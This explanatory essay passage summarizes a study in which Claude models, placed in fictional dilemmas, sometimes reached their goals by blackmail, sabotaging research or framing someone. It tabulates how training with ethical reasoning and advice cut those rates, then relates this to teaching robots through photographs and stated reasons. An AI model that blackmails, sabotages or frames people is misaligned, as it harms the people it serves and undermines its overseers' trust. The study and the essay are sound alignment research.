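The best evidence on explanations comes from text models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, where a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of tests. They trained copies of it on different sets of text, measured in tokens, the word fragments that such models read:

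| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader audit of the models' conduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit. The copy trained on advice did best, although its training data was much less like the test and about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest training set. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. The model's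 rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

A hundred photographs of the same success don't rule out the other possible goals, and thousands of refusals in similar dilemmas likewise fit both "act honestly" and "refuse in scenes like these". An explanation can favour the broader rule, but the texts with reasoning also differed in other ways. To make the advice, a model rewrote every reply to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better replies in general. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and their tests cover a limited range of situations.

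The researchers' explanation is closest to the bias view. They think that in situations that safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, and that the new documents and stories change what it falls back on. The results would also fit the intention view if the model used the stated reasons to work out what its makers wanted, and the experiments don't show which explanation is right.

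A reason added to a marked photograph could settle questions that no list of features can. If the person adds "so that the hot mug doesn't mark the table", the mug's colour and the direction of its handle become irrelevant without a picture of either. The reason also covers cases that nobody photographed, since a steel mug full of tea needs a coaster, a cold empty one doesn't, and a tile would work as well as a coaster. But it also allows things that the photographs had ruled out. A robot that aimed only to protect the table might cover it with a thick cloth and leave the mug anywhere, so the person would still need the photograph.

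Kutasov and colleagues' results apply only partly to such cases, because Claude already understood ethical arguments before this training, and both the training and the tests used text. A policy that receives only a picture and a mask can't be given a reason. One built on a vision-language model can read a written reason but may not act on it. Similarly, the robot that learned a new word for its owner's cup often recognized the cup but picked up a different one.

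Researchers could test this by training two copies of such a policy on the same marked photographs and movements. One copy would also get the person's reasons, and the other would get equally long descriptions of the movements. The researchers would then give both robots a hot mug and a tile, with no coaster in the room. If only the copy with reasons used the tile, the reasons would have taught it something that the examples alone had not.
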